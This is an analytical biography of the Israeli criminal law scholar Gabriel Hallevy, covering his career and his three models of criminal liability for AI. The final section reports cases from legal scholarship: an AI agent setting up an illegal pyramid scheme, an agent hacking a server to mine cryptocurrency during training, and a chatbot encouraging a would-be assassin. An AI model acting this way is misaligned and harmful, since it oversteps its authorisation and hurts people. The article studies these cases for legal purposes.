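# Gabriel Hallevy: Career and Work on Criminal Law and Artificial Intelligence

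## Who is Gabriel Hallevy, and how did the academic career develop?

Gabriel Hallevy (born 1973) is an Israeli professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College, a private college near Tel Aviv. Most of his books are Hebrew treatises for Israeli lawyers and law students, but readers outside Israel usually know him for his work on artificial intelligence. In 2010 he published some of the first articles on whether an AI system could itself be guilty of a crime, and he later developed them into two books. The articles set out three models of criminal liability for offences involving AI, and scholars have debated these models since.

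Nearly all the published information about Hallevy's career comes from his employer or from the author notes in his books. Authors usually supply the information in such notes themselves, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence. The degrees and posts still seem reliable, but the prizes and claims of influence are less certain.

### Degrees and ranks

Ono Academic College's *Professor Gabriel Hallevy Short CV* is the fullest dated record of Hallevy's career. He received an LL.B. in 2000 and an LL.M. in 2002 from Tel Aviv University, both magna cum laude, and a doctorate from the University of Haifa in 2007, summa cum laude. Ono's Faculty of Law made him a lecturer in 2006, a year before he received the doctorate. He became senior lecturer in 2008, associate professor in 2011 and full professor in 2013.

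Academic colleges in Israel grant degrees but focus mainly on teaching, while the universities do most of the country's research and train most of its doctoral students. The colleges, many of which opened in the 1990s, concentrate on bachelor's and master's degrees, and the private ones rely largely on tuition fees. Hallevy's teaching fits this pattern, since every course on the CV is part of a bachelor's or master's programme.

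Hallevy's CV notes that his last two promotions were confirmed by the Council for Higher Education, the state body that accredits Israeli institutions and authorises their degrees. Universities appoint their own professors through internal committees, but colleges have generally had to submit candidates for associate and full professor to the Council, which has academics from elsewhere assess their publications. That would explain why the CV has no such note beside the 2006 and 2008 posts. People outside Ono therefore twice judged Hallevy's record good enough for promotion. They were not endorsing any particular theory in it, and the writing on AI was a small part of what he had published by then.

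According to a later author note, Google Play's *Gabriel Hallevy*, the Council promoted him in 2013. The CV describes the process more exactly, with the college promoting him and the Council confirming the promotion.

Israel has four main academic ranks where American universities have three, and Israelis writing for foreign readers sometimes translate "senior lecturer" as "associate professor". Netanya Academic College's *ד"ר שוקי שגב*, a profile of the law lecturer Joshua Segev, uses both titles for Segev. The author note on the site of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln translates Hallevy's ranks the same way, so it seems at first to contradict the CV.

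| Year | Rank on Ono's CV | Rank in the booksellers' note |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Lecturer (Assistant Professor) | no mention |
| 2008 | Senior Lecturer | "Senior Lecturer (Associate Professor)", one year after the doctorate |
| 2011 | Associate Professor | "Professor", at age 37 |
| 2013 | Full Professor | no mention |

In the note, "Professor" must mean the associate professorship of 2011. VIAF, a shared catalogue of author names built from library records, gives Hallevy's birth year as 1973, and someone born that year was 37 for parts of 2010 and 2011. The note also mentions twelve books. Hallevy reached that number in 2012, counting every volume separately, so the note was probably written around then, before the last promotion.

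Ono Academic College's website has two versions of his faculty profile, both titled *Prof. Gabriel Hallevy*. One describes him as a "full-time Professor of Law" and the other as a "Full Professor of Law". The first phrase refers to his employment terms and the second to his rank, so both can be true.

### Practice, teaching and other posts

Hallevy has also worked as a private lawyer in criminal, civil and commercial law, according to an Ono Academic College profile. The profile has no dates, firm or cases, so it is unclear whether Hallevy practiced law before teaching or at the same time.

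The CV lists nineteen different courses (private international law appears twice). The core subjects are criminal law, criminal procedure and evidence, each with a seminar. There is also a master's course on derivative criminal liability, the subject of one of Hallevy's English books. The other courses cover labour law, insolvency, comparative law, private international law (the rules that decide which country's law governs a dispute), and company and securities law for business students. None of the listed courses concerns technology. "Advanced Technology Law" appears only in the faculty profiles, and "AI and Cyber Law" only in the Google Play note. The latest date on the CV is 2013, so Hallevy seems to have started teaching about AI some years after starting to research it, though an undated list of courses is weak evidence.

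The booksellers' note lists three further posts: visiting professor at the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law from 2007 to 2009, editor in chief of the *Ono Academic College Law Review*, and member of the editorial boards of six international law reviews, which it does not name. The German bookseller Schweitzer Online has the same text on its page for *The Matrix of Derivative Criminal Liability*, so the two pages amount to one source. The CV covers only degrees, ranks, languages and courses, so the absence of these posts from it is not evidence against them. The title of visiting professor applied only to the visit, and at Ono during those years Hallevy was first a lecturer and then a senior lecturer.

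### Prizes, dates and superlatives

The accounts differ most over an honour from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Ono, Hallevy's own college, calls it a "certificate of appreciation" for Hallevy's research. The text on Akademibokhandeln calls it a "special honorary prize" awarded in 2007 and describes it as "the highest academic prize in Israel". That description is hard to accept, because the state's highest honour for scholars is the Israel Prize, a different award, and Ono's wording is much more modest. Probably both accounts refer to the same honour, given in the year of Hallevy's doctorate, and the booksellers' text exaggerates it.

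*Globes*, an Israeli business newspaper, chose Hallevy as one of the forty most promising Israelis under forty. Ono dates this to 2013, and the Google Play note puts it in the same year as the full professorship, but the newspaper's own article on the choice is dated 6 July 2011. Hallevy was under forty then and may still have been for part of 2013, so age doesn't settle the date. The dated newspaper article is still better evidence than a line in a later profile. Hallevy became an associate professor in 2011, and a later writer who mentioned only the promotion to full professor may have moved the listing to 2013 along with it.

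According to the same Google Play note, the 2013 promotion made Hallevy "Israel's youngest full professor of law", at 39 or 40. This may well be right, but it does not appear in the CV or the faculty profiles, and checking it would require the ages of all the other full professors in Israeli law faculties that year. A shorter version, "Israel's youngest law professor", also circulates. It is a broader claim, since it also covers associate professors, and has even less support.

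Some of the claims in the booksellers' text are accurate, or partly so. According to that text, Hallevy wrote the most popular criminal law textbook in Israel, in four volumes and over 4,000 pages. The four volumes of *Theory of Criminal Law* (2009–2010) do come to 4,009 pages, but there is no figure for the book's popularity. The text also lists the law reviews of Harvard, Cardozo and other American universities among Hallevy's publications. The Harvard article appeared in the *Harvard Negotiation Law Review* and the Cardozo one in the *Cardozo Journal of Law & Gender*. Both are specialist journals at those law schools, not the general law reviews a reader would naturally assume.

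### Hallevy in the Israeli courts

The booksellers' text claims that the Israeli Supreme Court frequently cites Hallevy and "has embraced most of his original ideas in criminal law". Its examples are a conspiracy test in the law of complicity, a model for interpreting criminal norms, and a test of insanity. The later Google Play note changes "most" to "many", and neither text names a judgment.

The claim that judges frequently cite Hallevy's work is easier to believe than the claim that they have adopted it. Judges do consult long treatises, and Israeli criminal law scholars make the same claim about citation elsewhere. University of Haifa's *Prof. Oren Gazal-Ayal* (2026) has an almost identical line about that scholar's papers. Establishing adoption would require at least one case in which judges had a choice of tests and chose Hallevy's, and the biographies contain no such case.

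There is independent evidence that Israeli lawyers use the treatise. Shaul Cohen (2016), a prosecutor in the criminal department of the State Attorney's Office, cites its fourth volume in *ביצוע בצוותא ברשלנות* ("Joint Perpetration by Negligence"), an article in Tel Aviv University's law review. Homicide offences require that the victim be a "person", and Cohen cites Hallevy for the customary view that this requirement is a circumstance of the offence. For the rival view, that it belongs to the result, Cohen cites a 2014 Supreme Court case. Cohen uses the treatise as lawyers use a standard textbook, to support a standard position, which is quite different from a court adopting an original idea.

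Cohen's article also bears on complicity, the first of the three areas in which Hallevy is supposed to have persuaded the Court. It examines a Supreme Court judgment of October 2013 about two minors who picked up wooden beams and went to confront a man. One struck him on the head, and he died a few days later. The Court had to decide whether the minor who hit nobody could be a joint perpetrator of causing death by negligence, although he had not realised that anyone might die. It held that he could not. Cohen explains that the Court relied on a theory from S. Z. Feller, whose own Hebrew treatise on the foundations of criminal law dates from the 1980s.

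Israeli courts had also settled how to distinguish joint perpetrators from mere helpers before Hallevy took his first law degree in 2000. Afik Law's *Criminal Case (Tel Aviv) 40013/05 State of Israel v. Uri Resch* (2011) is an English translation of a trial judgment that quotes the Supreme Court's test at length. Under that test, joint perpetrators act as one body and share control over the crime from the inside, while a helper contributes from the outside. The test comes from a 1990s decision that drew on a 1990 article by Mordechai Kremnitzer.

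The Court could still have adopted a test of Hallevy's on some other question of complicity, since these are only two of a great many judgments and the 2013 one concerned negligence in particular. But on two central questions in the field, the judges took their theory from older scholars, so "most of his original ideas" looks like an exaggeration in an author note. Until someone produces the cases, it remains only a claim by Hallevy's publishers.

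### What a criminal law theorist studies

Theorists of criminal law work mainly on the rules common to all offences, and several of these rules apply to the case of the wooden beams. The external element (*actus reus*) consists of the conduct, here swinging the beam; the circumstances, here that the victim was a human being; and, for some offences, a result, here the death. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that the offence requires, such as awareness or intent. The trial court acquitted both minors of manslaughter because it found that neither had been aware that the man might die, though the one who struck the blow was later convicted of it under an agreement on appeal. Negligence is a lower standard than awareness, met when a person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position could and should have noticed. Under strict liability, which covers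 many minor traffic offences, the prosecution does not have to prove even negligence. Derivative liability depends on an offence that a person commits or plans with or through someone else. A helper, for example, is normally liable only if there is a main offence. The principle of legality forbids punishing anyone except under a law that had already defined the offence. Israel's penal code begins with this principle, under the heading "Legality of Punishment" in the State of Israel's *Preliminary Part (626/1996)*.

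## Which fields of criminal law did Hallevy work in, and how did the writing on AI begin?

Hallevy wrote four books in English that each set out a general theory of one area of criminal law. The first deals with the principle of legality, and the other three with derivative liability, sentencing and insanity.

In *A Modern Treatise on the Principle of Legality in Criminal Law* (2010), Hallevy asks when a law may impose punishment. He divides the question into four: which sources of law can create an offence, when it applies, where it applies, and how judges may interpret it.

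In *The Matrix of Derivative Criminal Liability* (2012), Hallevy asks who is liable for a crime that involves several people. In one of his examples, a man who wants somebody dead gets a friend to ask a professional killer, who commits the murder. No legal system explicitly defines an offence of inciting someone to incite, yet the man's request led to the killing. Hallevy wants a single theory that can decide such cases, and he uses "derivative" broadly to cover attempts as well as incitement, helping and joint perpetration.

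In *The Right to Be Punished*, Hallevy (2013) asks how courts should set a punishment. He imagines a 29-year-old man with no criminal record who steals a neighbour's car two weeks after losing his job, with a wife and son to support. He asks why a prison sentence of three years would be right and one of two years and eleven months wrong. Hallevy criticises courts for deciding guilt by strict rules but sentencing by vague ones, although the principle of legality requires certainty in both.

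In *The Matrix of Insanity in Modern Criminal Law*, Hallevy (2015) writes about offenders who lack the capacity for guilt. He disputes the assumption that insanity is a natural phenomenon that law and medicine have jointly defined, and approaches it through the structure of fault in criminal law.

Besides his Hebrew treatise on criminal law, Hallevy has written four-volume Hebrew treatises on criminal procedure (2011) and evidence (2013), which together run to nearly 7,000 pages.

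Hallevy's first three English books grew out of his lectures at Ono, according to their prefaces. Across the English books, he counts four fundamental principles of criminal law: legality, conduct, culpability and personal liability. He treats derivative liability as the most important application of personal liability. He also regards law as part of science, by which he seems to mean that a few general principles should settle every case, including cases that nobody had in mind. That outlook probably made AI attractive as a subject, because a robot that kills somebody is a good test of rules that are supposed to be general.

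### The first articles on AI

Hallevy's first American articles on AI came out in 2010, the same year as the book on legality. They were a small part of that year's work, which also included articles on culture-based crimes against women and on repeat offenders.

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, asked whether the growing intelligence of "AI entities" makes them subject to legal control in the same way as other legal entities. The article, published in the *Akron Intellectual Property Journal*, introduced his three models of criminal liability. Under the perpetration-via-another model, the offender is the human who uses the AI system as an instrument. The natural-probable-consequence model covers a programmer or user who did not intend the system's offence but should have foreseen it. Under the direct liability model, the system itself is the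 offender.

Hallevy began *I, Robot – I, Criminal*, an article for the *Syracuse Science & Technology Law Reporter*, with the public's fear of robots. As long as people used robots as mere tools, he wrote, there was no real difference between a robot and a screwdriver, a car or a telephone. He thought people feared AI robots mostly because they did not consider the robots subject to criminal law.

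Hallevy (2015), in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, recalls that his 2010 articles appeared in the United States and Australia. The Australian one was probably "Virtual Criminal Responsibility", in the *Original Law Review*. Bibliographies date it to 2010 or 2011, but 2010 seems the better date, since the later year may come from a copy dated May 2011 on SSRN, a site where researchers post papers. His other Australian article on AI, about unmanned vehicles, is too late to be the one he meant, as it is in volume 21 of the *Journal of Law, Information and Science*, which some writers cite as 2011 and others as 2012.

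The question of how the law should classify AI predates Hallevy's work. He cites a 1981 article, Sam Lehman-Wilzig's "Frankenstein Unbound", whose subtitle refers to a legal definition of artificial intelligence. But as late as 2015 he wrote that liability for crimes involving AI had "not been widely researched".

### Where the interest came from

The 2015 preface explains how each of the AI works led to the next, but neither it nor the 2013 *Boston Globe* article that quoted Hallevy explains what first drew him to machines. The early notes to the Akron article, preserved in a Turkish translation, give a hint. They cite a 2009 paper on robot safety by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun as a source for information in the text, so Hallevy was reading about robot safety not long before he published on robots and crime. The paper may have started his interest, or he may have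 found it while looking for examples to support an idea he already had.

His work on derivative liability is a likelier source, though this is an inference from the texts and he does not say so. He had published an 824-page Hebrew book on complicity in 2008, and two of the three AI models are old doctrines from that field. An adult who sends a small child to steal is legally the thief, and the child is an innocent agent. The perpetration-via-another model puts the machine in the child's place. The natural-probable-consequence model adapts a rule about accomplices, under which someone who joins in a robbery may also be liable for a foreseeable killing by a partner.

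Hallevy's 2012 book on derivative liability has sections on both doctrines. He cites it, alongside American cases on accomplice liability, in the notes to a conference paper that later restated the models. He also chose "complicity" as one of four keywords for an earlier version of that paper. These details fit the idea that he already had most of the legal concepts he needed when he began writing about AI. They are weaker evidence for the direct liability model, which treats the machine as an offender in its own right and draws more on the general rules on the external and mental elements.

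### From articles to books

In the 2015 preface, Hallevy says that readers pushed the work forward. Each article brought in "dozens of comments", and he decided it was time for what he calls a narrow generalisation, *When Robots Kill*, which Northeastern University Press and the University Press of New England published in 2013. He says it covers physical robots with AI software that commit homicide themselves and leaves out derivative liability. Although the book was academic, he tried to reach people other than legal scholars.

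More comments followed, some asking for a full treatment that went beyond physical robots and homicide. Hallevy responded with *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which Springer published in 2015. It covers both direct and derivative liability, every type of offence, and every type of advanced AI system, including those still being planned. He called it a professional textbook and accepted that it might not reach a wide public.

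This history is plausible, but it is the author's own version, written to introduce the second book. He doesn't name or quote any of the people who commented. An author introducing a new book also has some reason to make the previous one look narrower than it was, and there are signs that Hallevy did. The blurb for his *When Robots Kill* mentions software as well as robots, and advertises a theory of criminal liability that covers the manufacturer, the programmer, the user and everyone else involved. According to the *Boston Globe*, the book also discusses robots that commit less serious offences than murder. Homicide was probably its main case, and the restriction to homicide became clearer in hindsight.

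The 2015 book is organised like a general textbook of criminal law. Hallevy covers the external element, the mental element, the defences and punishment in turn, explaining the ordinary rule for each and then applying it to AI. He gives about twenty pages to the external element and about eighty to the mental element, which suggests he expected the mental element to be more difficult. Showing that a machine was aware of anything is much harder than showing that it moved its arm and struck a worker, which is fairly easy.

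The AI textbook seems to apply Hallevy's general theory to a new kind of defendant, and it draws on his other fields too. The chapter on punishment uses the same four purposes as *The Right to Be Punished*, which are retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation. The book also covers derivative liability, since AI systems can figure in it as accomplices as well as perpetrators or instruments. The chapter on defences deals separately with those that depend on the offender personally, including insanity, the subject of another book Hallevy published that year.

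*AI and the Criminal Law*, a review on the Pattis Blog, recommends the textbook to anyone who wants a systematic overview, because "there is nowhere else to go". But the reviewer found some of the sentences unintelligible, thought that the many footnotes to cases did not clarify the arguments, and called the book, as edited, "a professional embarrassment" for Springer.

### Press coverage in 2013

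*When Robots Kill* got attention outside law faculties. Hallevy's 2015 preface lists reviews in the *Washington Post*, the *Boston Globe* and the *Chronicle Review*, the ideas section of an American newspaper for academics. At least one of these was more a feature than a review. The *Globe* published *Should we put robots on trial?* (Neyfakh, 2013) on 1 March 2013, when the book was still forthcoming. Hallevy told the paper that "we are in a vacuum—a legal vacuum" and that nobody knew how to treat these machines.

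The article also covers other people working on the subject. Neyfakh spoke to Samir Chopra, a philosopher who had written a book with the lawyer Laurence White about programs that make contracts without human intervention. Chopra wanted the law to treat such programs as agents of the companies that run them, somewhat like a bus driver who works for a transport authority. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was organising a conference on robot law at Stanford, asked how far to limit tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to encourage the technology. The University of Miami had held a conference on robot law the year before. Hallevy was one of several people in a small new field, and the one in the article who approached it as a specialist in criminal law.

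Journalists kept writing about the book after the first wave of coverage. *Roombas in the Big House?*, in the American libertarian magazine Reason, used it to discuss who commits the crime when a bot belonging to a group of artists makes an illegal purchase, and how anyone could punish a machine. The book had therefore reached at least some of its intended general readers.

### Later papers, translations and talks

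After 2015 Hallevy mostly applied the theory to new areas or restated it. A 2015 working paper, "AI v. IP", dealt with intellectual property offences by AI entities. It seems to have been the basis for a 2018 chapter on the same offences in virtual and augmented reality, in a research handbook published by Edward Elgar.

Hallevy returned to the three models in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019), a sixteen-page paper on SSRN that readers have downloaded nearly 2,000 times. Judging from the abstracts, the substance is close to that of his 2010 work, but "AI entities" has become "AI systems", and "perpetration-via-another" has become "perpetration-by-another".

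The Akron article is the most widely translated. Müslüm Fincan, a lawyer from Gaziantep who was then a doctoral student in Germany, translated it into Turkish in 2018 and thanked Hallevy for agreeing to the translation. A Chinese version comes from Tongji University in Shanghai. A journal at Sofia University has also published *The criminal liability of Artificial Intelligence entities*, which has the same title and three models as the Akron article. It looks like a Bulgarian translation, but the match does not prove that the text is Hallevy's.

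A Chinese book under Hallevy's name followed in 2019. Its title means roughly "Criminal Robots: Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law", so it is probably a translation of *When Robots Kill*. The author note on Google Play adds Korean to the list of languages. Hallevy contributed a piece, "Dangerous Robots", to a Korean collection in 2018, but that may have been a new essay rather than a translation.

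The same note mentions an appearance at Brain Bar, a festival in Budapest, and a "TED lecture", which was "The Future of Thinking" at TEDxBucharest. Local organisers run TEDx events under licence from TED, so this was a smaller occasion than the note suggests. Hallevy also wrote a four-volume treatise on evidence, but was invited to both events because of the work on AI.

In 2022 Hallevy presented the three models again at a conference on autonomous systems and the law at the University of Lisbon. The conference paper came out in a Springer volume in 2024, with the same title as the 2019 paper and a nearly identical abstract. Large language models had come into wide use between the conference and the book, but apart from Hallevy's own books, the paper's reference list contains nothing later than 2009.

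## What does Hallevy argue about crimes involving AI, and how well does the argument stand up?

In the preface to the 2015 book, Hallevy writes that perhaps no machine should be criminally liable, at least for now, but that "if basic definitions of criminal law are not changed, this odd consequence is inevitable". Because this thesis is conditional, anyone who finds criminal liability for machines absurd has to say which definition should change.

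According to the preface, the 2010 articles had already made this conditional point, but the Akron article was bolder. In its authorised Turkish translation, *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu*, Hallevy (2018) argues that it would be wrong to leave AI entities outside the criminal law, and ends by asking what more anyone could need.

### One death and three models

In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Alice Giannini quotes an example from the 2015 book that helps distinguish Hallevy's three models. A medical system diagnoses diseases from patients' symptoms, using generalisations it has learned from earlier cases. It misdiagnoses one patient, who receives the wrong treatment and dies. Who is guilty, and of what, depends on how the error happened.

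If the programmer built the system to kill patients, the programmer is guilty of murder under the perpetration-via-another model. Because the programmer never touched the patient, the law treats the system's conduct as the programmer's own and combines it with the programmer's intent. The system has the same legal status as a dog that attacks on its owner's command. A user can also be the offender, for instance by ordering a household robot to assault anyone who comes in. In the Akron article, Hallevy limits the model to systems that lack advanced capabilities and to crimes that don't use them. The model does not fit a system that commits an offence based on its own accumulated experience.

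If the programmer wanted to help patients but did careless work, the natural-probable-consequence model seems to apply, but accounts of the model conflict. Giannini places pure negligence outside it because Hallevy wrote in 2015 that it deals with "unplanned developments of a planned delinquent event". Yet in the medical example, where nobody plans a crime, Hallevy says this kind of liability may be relevant to the programmer.

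The Akron article clears up most of the conflict, because Hallevy's model treats two kinds of case differently. A programmer who was merely negligent is liable only for an offence of negligence, if the legal system has one. The careless programmer of the medical system could therefore be guilty of negligent homicide but not of murder. A programmer who planned one crime, however, is fully liable if the system commits another. If somebody programs a robot to rob a bank and it kills a person who resists, the programmer is liable for murder or manslaughter as well as the robbery, even if they never planned a death. Giannini's summary and the medical example place the negligent programmer under different headings, but the programmer's liability is the same under both. A programmer who took proper care is not liable at all.

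For careless programmers, the model adds little to the ordinary law of negligent homicide. It matters most for the bank robber, where it relies on a rule about accomplices that lawmakers and judges have since restricted. The notes to the Akron article cite a 1996 California case for the rule, but California's legislature ended its use for murder in 2018. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2016 that foreseeing a partner's further crime is evidence of intending to assist it but is not enough for guilt by itself.

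Even simple negligence raises a problem of foresight. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame*, point out that neither the makers nor the users of a robot can foresee everything it might do. They know for certain only that it will find solutions of its own. The programmer of a diagnostic system can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, but perhaps nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake that kills a patient. Hallevy requires that the programmer should have foreseen the specific offence. A court would still have to decide how closely the death the programmer could have foreseen must match the one that happened.

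It may also be hard to find the responsible programmer. Giannini cites a 2017 thesis in which D. J. J. Kim calls it "a monumental task" to attribute every line of code to an individual, and objects that Hallevy's models leave out hardware manufacturers. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022), in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, illustrate both objections with an invented company that has 2,000 programmers around the world and buys the hardware for its self-driving car from a manufacturer with a history of violating safety standards. They add that strangers can modify the code if it is open source.

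Hallevy's 2015 preface does name manufacturers among the possible offenders, and a prosecutor could charge a reckless manufacturer under the ordinary law without using any of the three models. The objection about programmers is stronger, because a negligence offence normally requires that the defendant's own carelessness led to the death.

### How a machine could be guilty

In the last version of the medical case, the error comes from what the system learned by itself. Hallevy considers the system negligent, and so guilty of negligent homicide under the direct liability model. Its guilt is in addition to that of any human involved.

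Hallevy's argument depends on the claim that criminal liability requires only the external and mental elements of the offence. A spider that bites someone commits no crime, and a parrot that repeats an insult does not commit libel, because both lack the mental element. An AI system does not need to be creative to be liable, because the law does not require creativity of people. Only a few offences, such as hate crimes, require emotions, and Hallevy accepts that AI systems cannot commit those.

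Hallevy finds the external element easy to satisfy. In the 2015 book, any physical performance counts as conduct, whoever or whatever performs it, and where there is a duty to act, doing nothing is enough. This drops the traditional requirement that an act be a willed bodily movement. Giannini notes that Hallevy's view is far from the dominant one in Western criminal law, and *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* treats whether an AI system can "act" at all as the first question for legislators. Hallevy wants to leave everything mental to the next step. But on his view even very simple machines, such as household appliances, perform conduct, so only the mental element can rule them out as defendants.

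Hallevy divides awareness into taking in facts through the senses and forming a general picture from them. His example is a robot guard that detects a movement, asks who is there, and checks the answer against its memory. A human guard does much the same but may fall asleep, so Hallevy concludes that machines meet this test better than people do. The conclusion follows only if awareness consists only of processing information. Someone who thinks awareness requires experience will say that the robot, however good its sensors are, has detected an intruder without being aware of one.

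In a 2015 review of *When Robots Kill*, Rachel Charney raised two relevant objections. Hallevy calls the machines that can be guilty "strong AI" but doesn't clearly summarize the minimum capabilities they need, so readers have to piece the definition together. He also wrote as though the theory applied to existing technology, when no machine of the time was advanced enough to meet his standard of awareness and will.

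The Akron article's opening example supports Charney's second objection. Hallevy describes a factory robot that killed a Japanese worker in 1981 after identifying him as a threat to its task and calculating how best to remove him. An industrial robot of 1981 almost certainly made no such judgment and was only repeating its programmed movements while the man was in the way.

Hallevy partly answers the first objection. He says an AI system needs only the capabilities the law requires and does not have to be an ideal thinking machine, so the threshold could vary by offence.

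Charney's point about capability is weaker now than it was in 2015. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook (2026) describes AI agents that plan, use software tools and solve problems with limited supervision. These agents fit Hallevy's definitions much better than a factory robot does. But they do not supply the missing definition, and their performance does not show that processing information amounts to awareness. Krook thinks AI systems cannot have a guilty mind because they have no mind under the current legal definition.

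Hallevy's argument about intent extends a legal presumption about people to AI systems. The law presumes that a person intended a result if they acted knowingly and foresaw the result as highly probable. A chess program can estimate how likely a move is to win and choose the move on that basis. If a system can calculate that its conduct will very probably kill someone, and goes ahead, Hallevy presumes that it intended the death. The presumption is reasonable for people because judges and jurors know from their own lives what it usually means to foresee a death and act anyway, but they have no such knowledge of machines.

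Gervais and Nay (2026) give some support to Hallevy's approach in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that legal intent has never simply described inner mental states, and that the law routinely infers or imputes it for its own purposes. If they are right, a court could find that an AI system had intent without first finding that it had a mind. But they also accept that AI systems are not legal persons, so their argument would not by itself make a machine a defendant.

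In the medical case, the relevant mental element is negligence. Hallevy would have a court ask three questions, with help from a computer scientist. Was the system unaware that the diagnosis was wrong? Is it generally capable of becoming aware of such facts? Could a reasonable person have been aware of this one? Under his test, the system was negligent if all three answers are yes, but not if even a careful doctor would have missed the disease.

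The question about general capability raises the dispute about awareness again, including for strict liability offences. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, suggests that on Hallevy's theory a self-driving car's program might be guilty of speeding, which is a strict liability offence. But according to Charney, Hallevy requires the capability for awareness even in strict liability offences. If so, a program without that capability would not be guilty of speeding.

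### The comparison with corporations

Hallevy answers people who find this too strange by pointing to the precedent of corporations. They have neither body nor soul, and for centuries the law held that they could not commit crimes. Then in 1635 an English court imposed criminal liability on one, and lawyers worked out how a corporation could meet the requirements of an offence. In the Akron article, Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between the criminal liability of corporations and that of AI entities.

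The legal scholar Ying Hu also supports punishing some robots. But as Giannini reports, she thinks Hallevy assumes that extending criminal liability from corporations to robots needs little justification, and she criticises him for not describing in detail which robots he means. Hu would limit liability to robots that make moral decisions, can communicate them to humans and act without immediate supervision. She argues that convicting these robots would express the community's disapproval and give victims some relief, and that the threat of conviction would encourage people who are not at fault to help investigators find those who are.

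Another difficulty is that corporations act through people. When a court finds that a company intended a fraud, it can usually point to a director or manager who intended it. An error that a medical system has learned from its data may not correspond to anything in anyone's mind. The history of corporations supports Hallevy by proving that a defendant need not be human, but it does not show where a machine's mental element would come from.

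### Punishing a machine

Hallevy's method for sentencing also follows the law on corporations. He asks what a punishment means for a human being, how it would affect an AI system, and which practical measure would have the same meaning. He applies these questions to five punishments in the Akron article.

| Punishment for a person | Hallevy's equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Death penalty | Deleting the software |
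| Imprisonment | Taking the system out of use for a fixed period |
| Suspended sentence | The same entry in the criminal record |
| Community service | Compulsory work for the public |
| Fine | Payment if the system has property, otherwise work for the public |

In the 2015 book, Hallevy thinks retribution and deterrence are useless as purposes of punishment for a machine, presumably because it neither suffers nor fears punishment, though they may be valuable against the humans who took part in the crime. He sees rehabilitation as suitable for a learning system, since further training could lead it to make better decisions, and incapacitation as the last resort for a system that further learning cannot correct.

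The medical system would therefore be retrained, or taken out of use if that failed. This is sensible, but a hospital or a regulator could order either measure without a trial. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) accept that punishing AI could have a general deterrent effect and express condemnation, but they reject the idea because it might be costly and would certainly require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

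Hallevy could reply that the machine's liability follows from existing definitions, whether or not anyone prefers it as a policy. But that reply applies only to the verdict, because a court or legislature would still have to choose to adopt the adapted punishments. It could reasonably ask whether something simpler would work as well.

### AI agents and the law in 2026

Krook's paper is about AI agents that hire people over the internet. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, paying people to establish the company and organise meetings. The user and the developer intended no crime, the agent is not a legal person, and the people it hired are liable only if they knew what they were helping with, so it is quite possible that nobody is liable. Krook says agents have already broken the law without instructions, and cites one that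 hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency while Alibaba researchers were training it.

Hallevy anticipated the structure of the pyramid scheme in 2010. The Akron article mentions a crime that an AI entity plans and a human carries out, and applies the direct liability model to the planner. If the hired workers knew nothing, the machine would be using them as innocent agents, reversing the usual roles in the perpetration-via-another model. The natural-probable-consequence model would help little, because fraud normally requires intent and a careless user or developer had none. Direct liability is therefore the only one of Hallevy's models under which there is clearly an offender.

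Krook finds that solution unsatisfying on practical grounds. Krook instead proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and offences requiring intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm.

No legal system appears to treat an AI system as an offender. Krook writes that the law currently treats AI as software or property. In a 2023 English case, a chatbot had encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen and set out to do so with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot itself was culpable. Krook thinks that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

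The basic definitions have hardly changed since 2010, yet the consequence that Hallevy called inevitable has not followed, which counts against his conditional thesis. One reason is that a crime requires a person whom the law recognises, as Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam explain is the case in Nigeria and most of the world. Corporations met that condition only because courts and legislatures decided to recognise them, and nobody has yet decided the same for AI systems. Hallevy's claim that the external and mental elements are sufficient leaves out this decision. Including it makes the thesis much weaker, because the existing definitions make a machine liable only if the law has first accepted that a machine can be a defendant.
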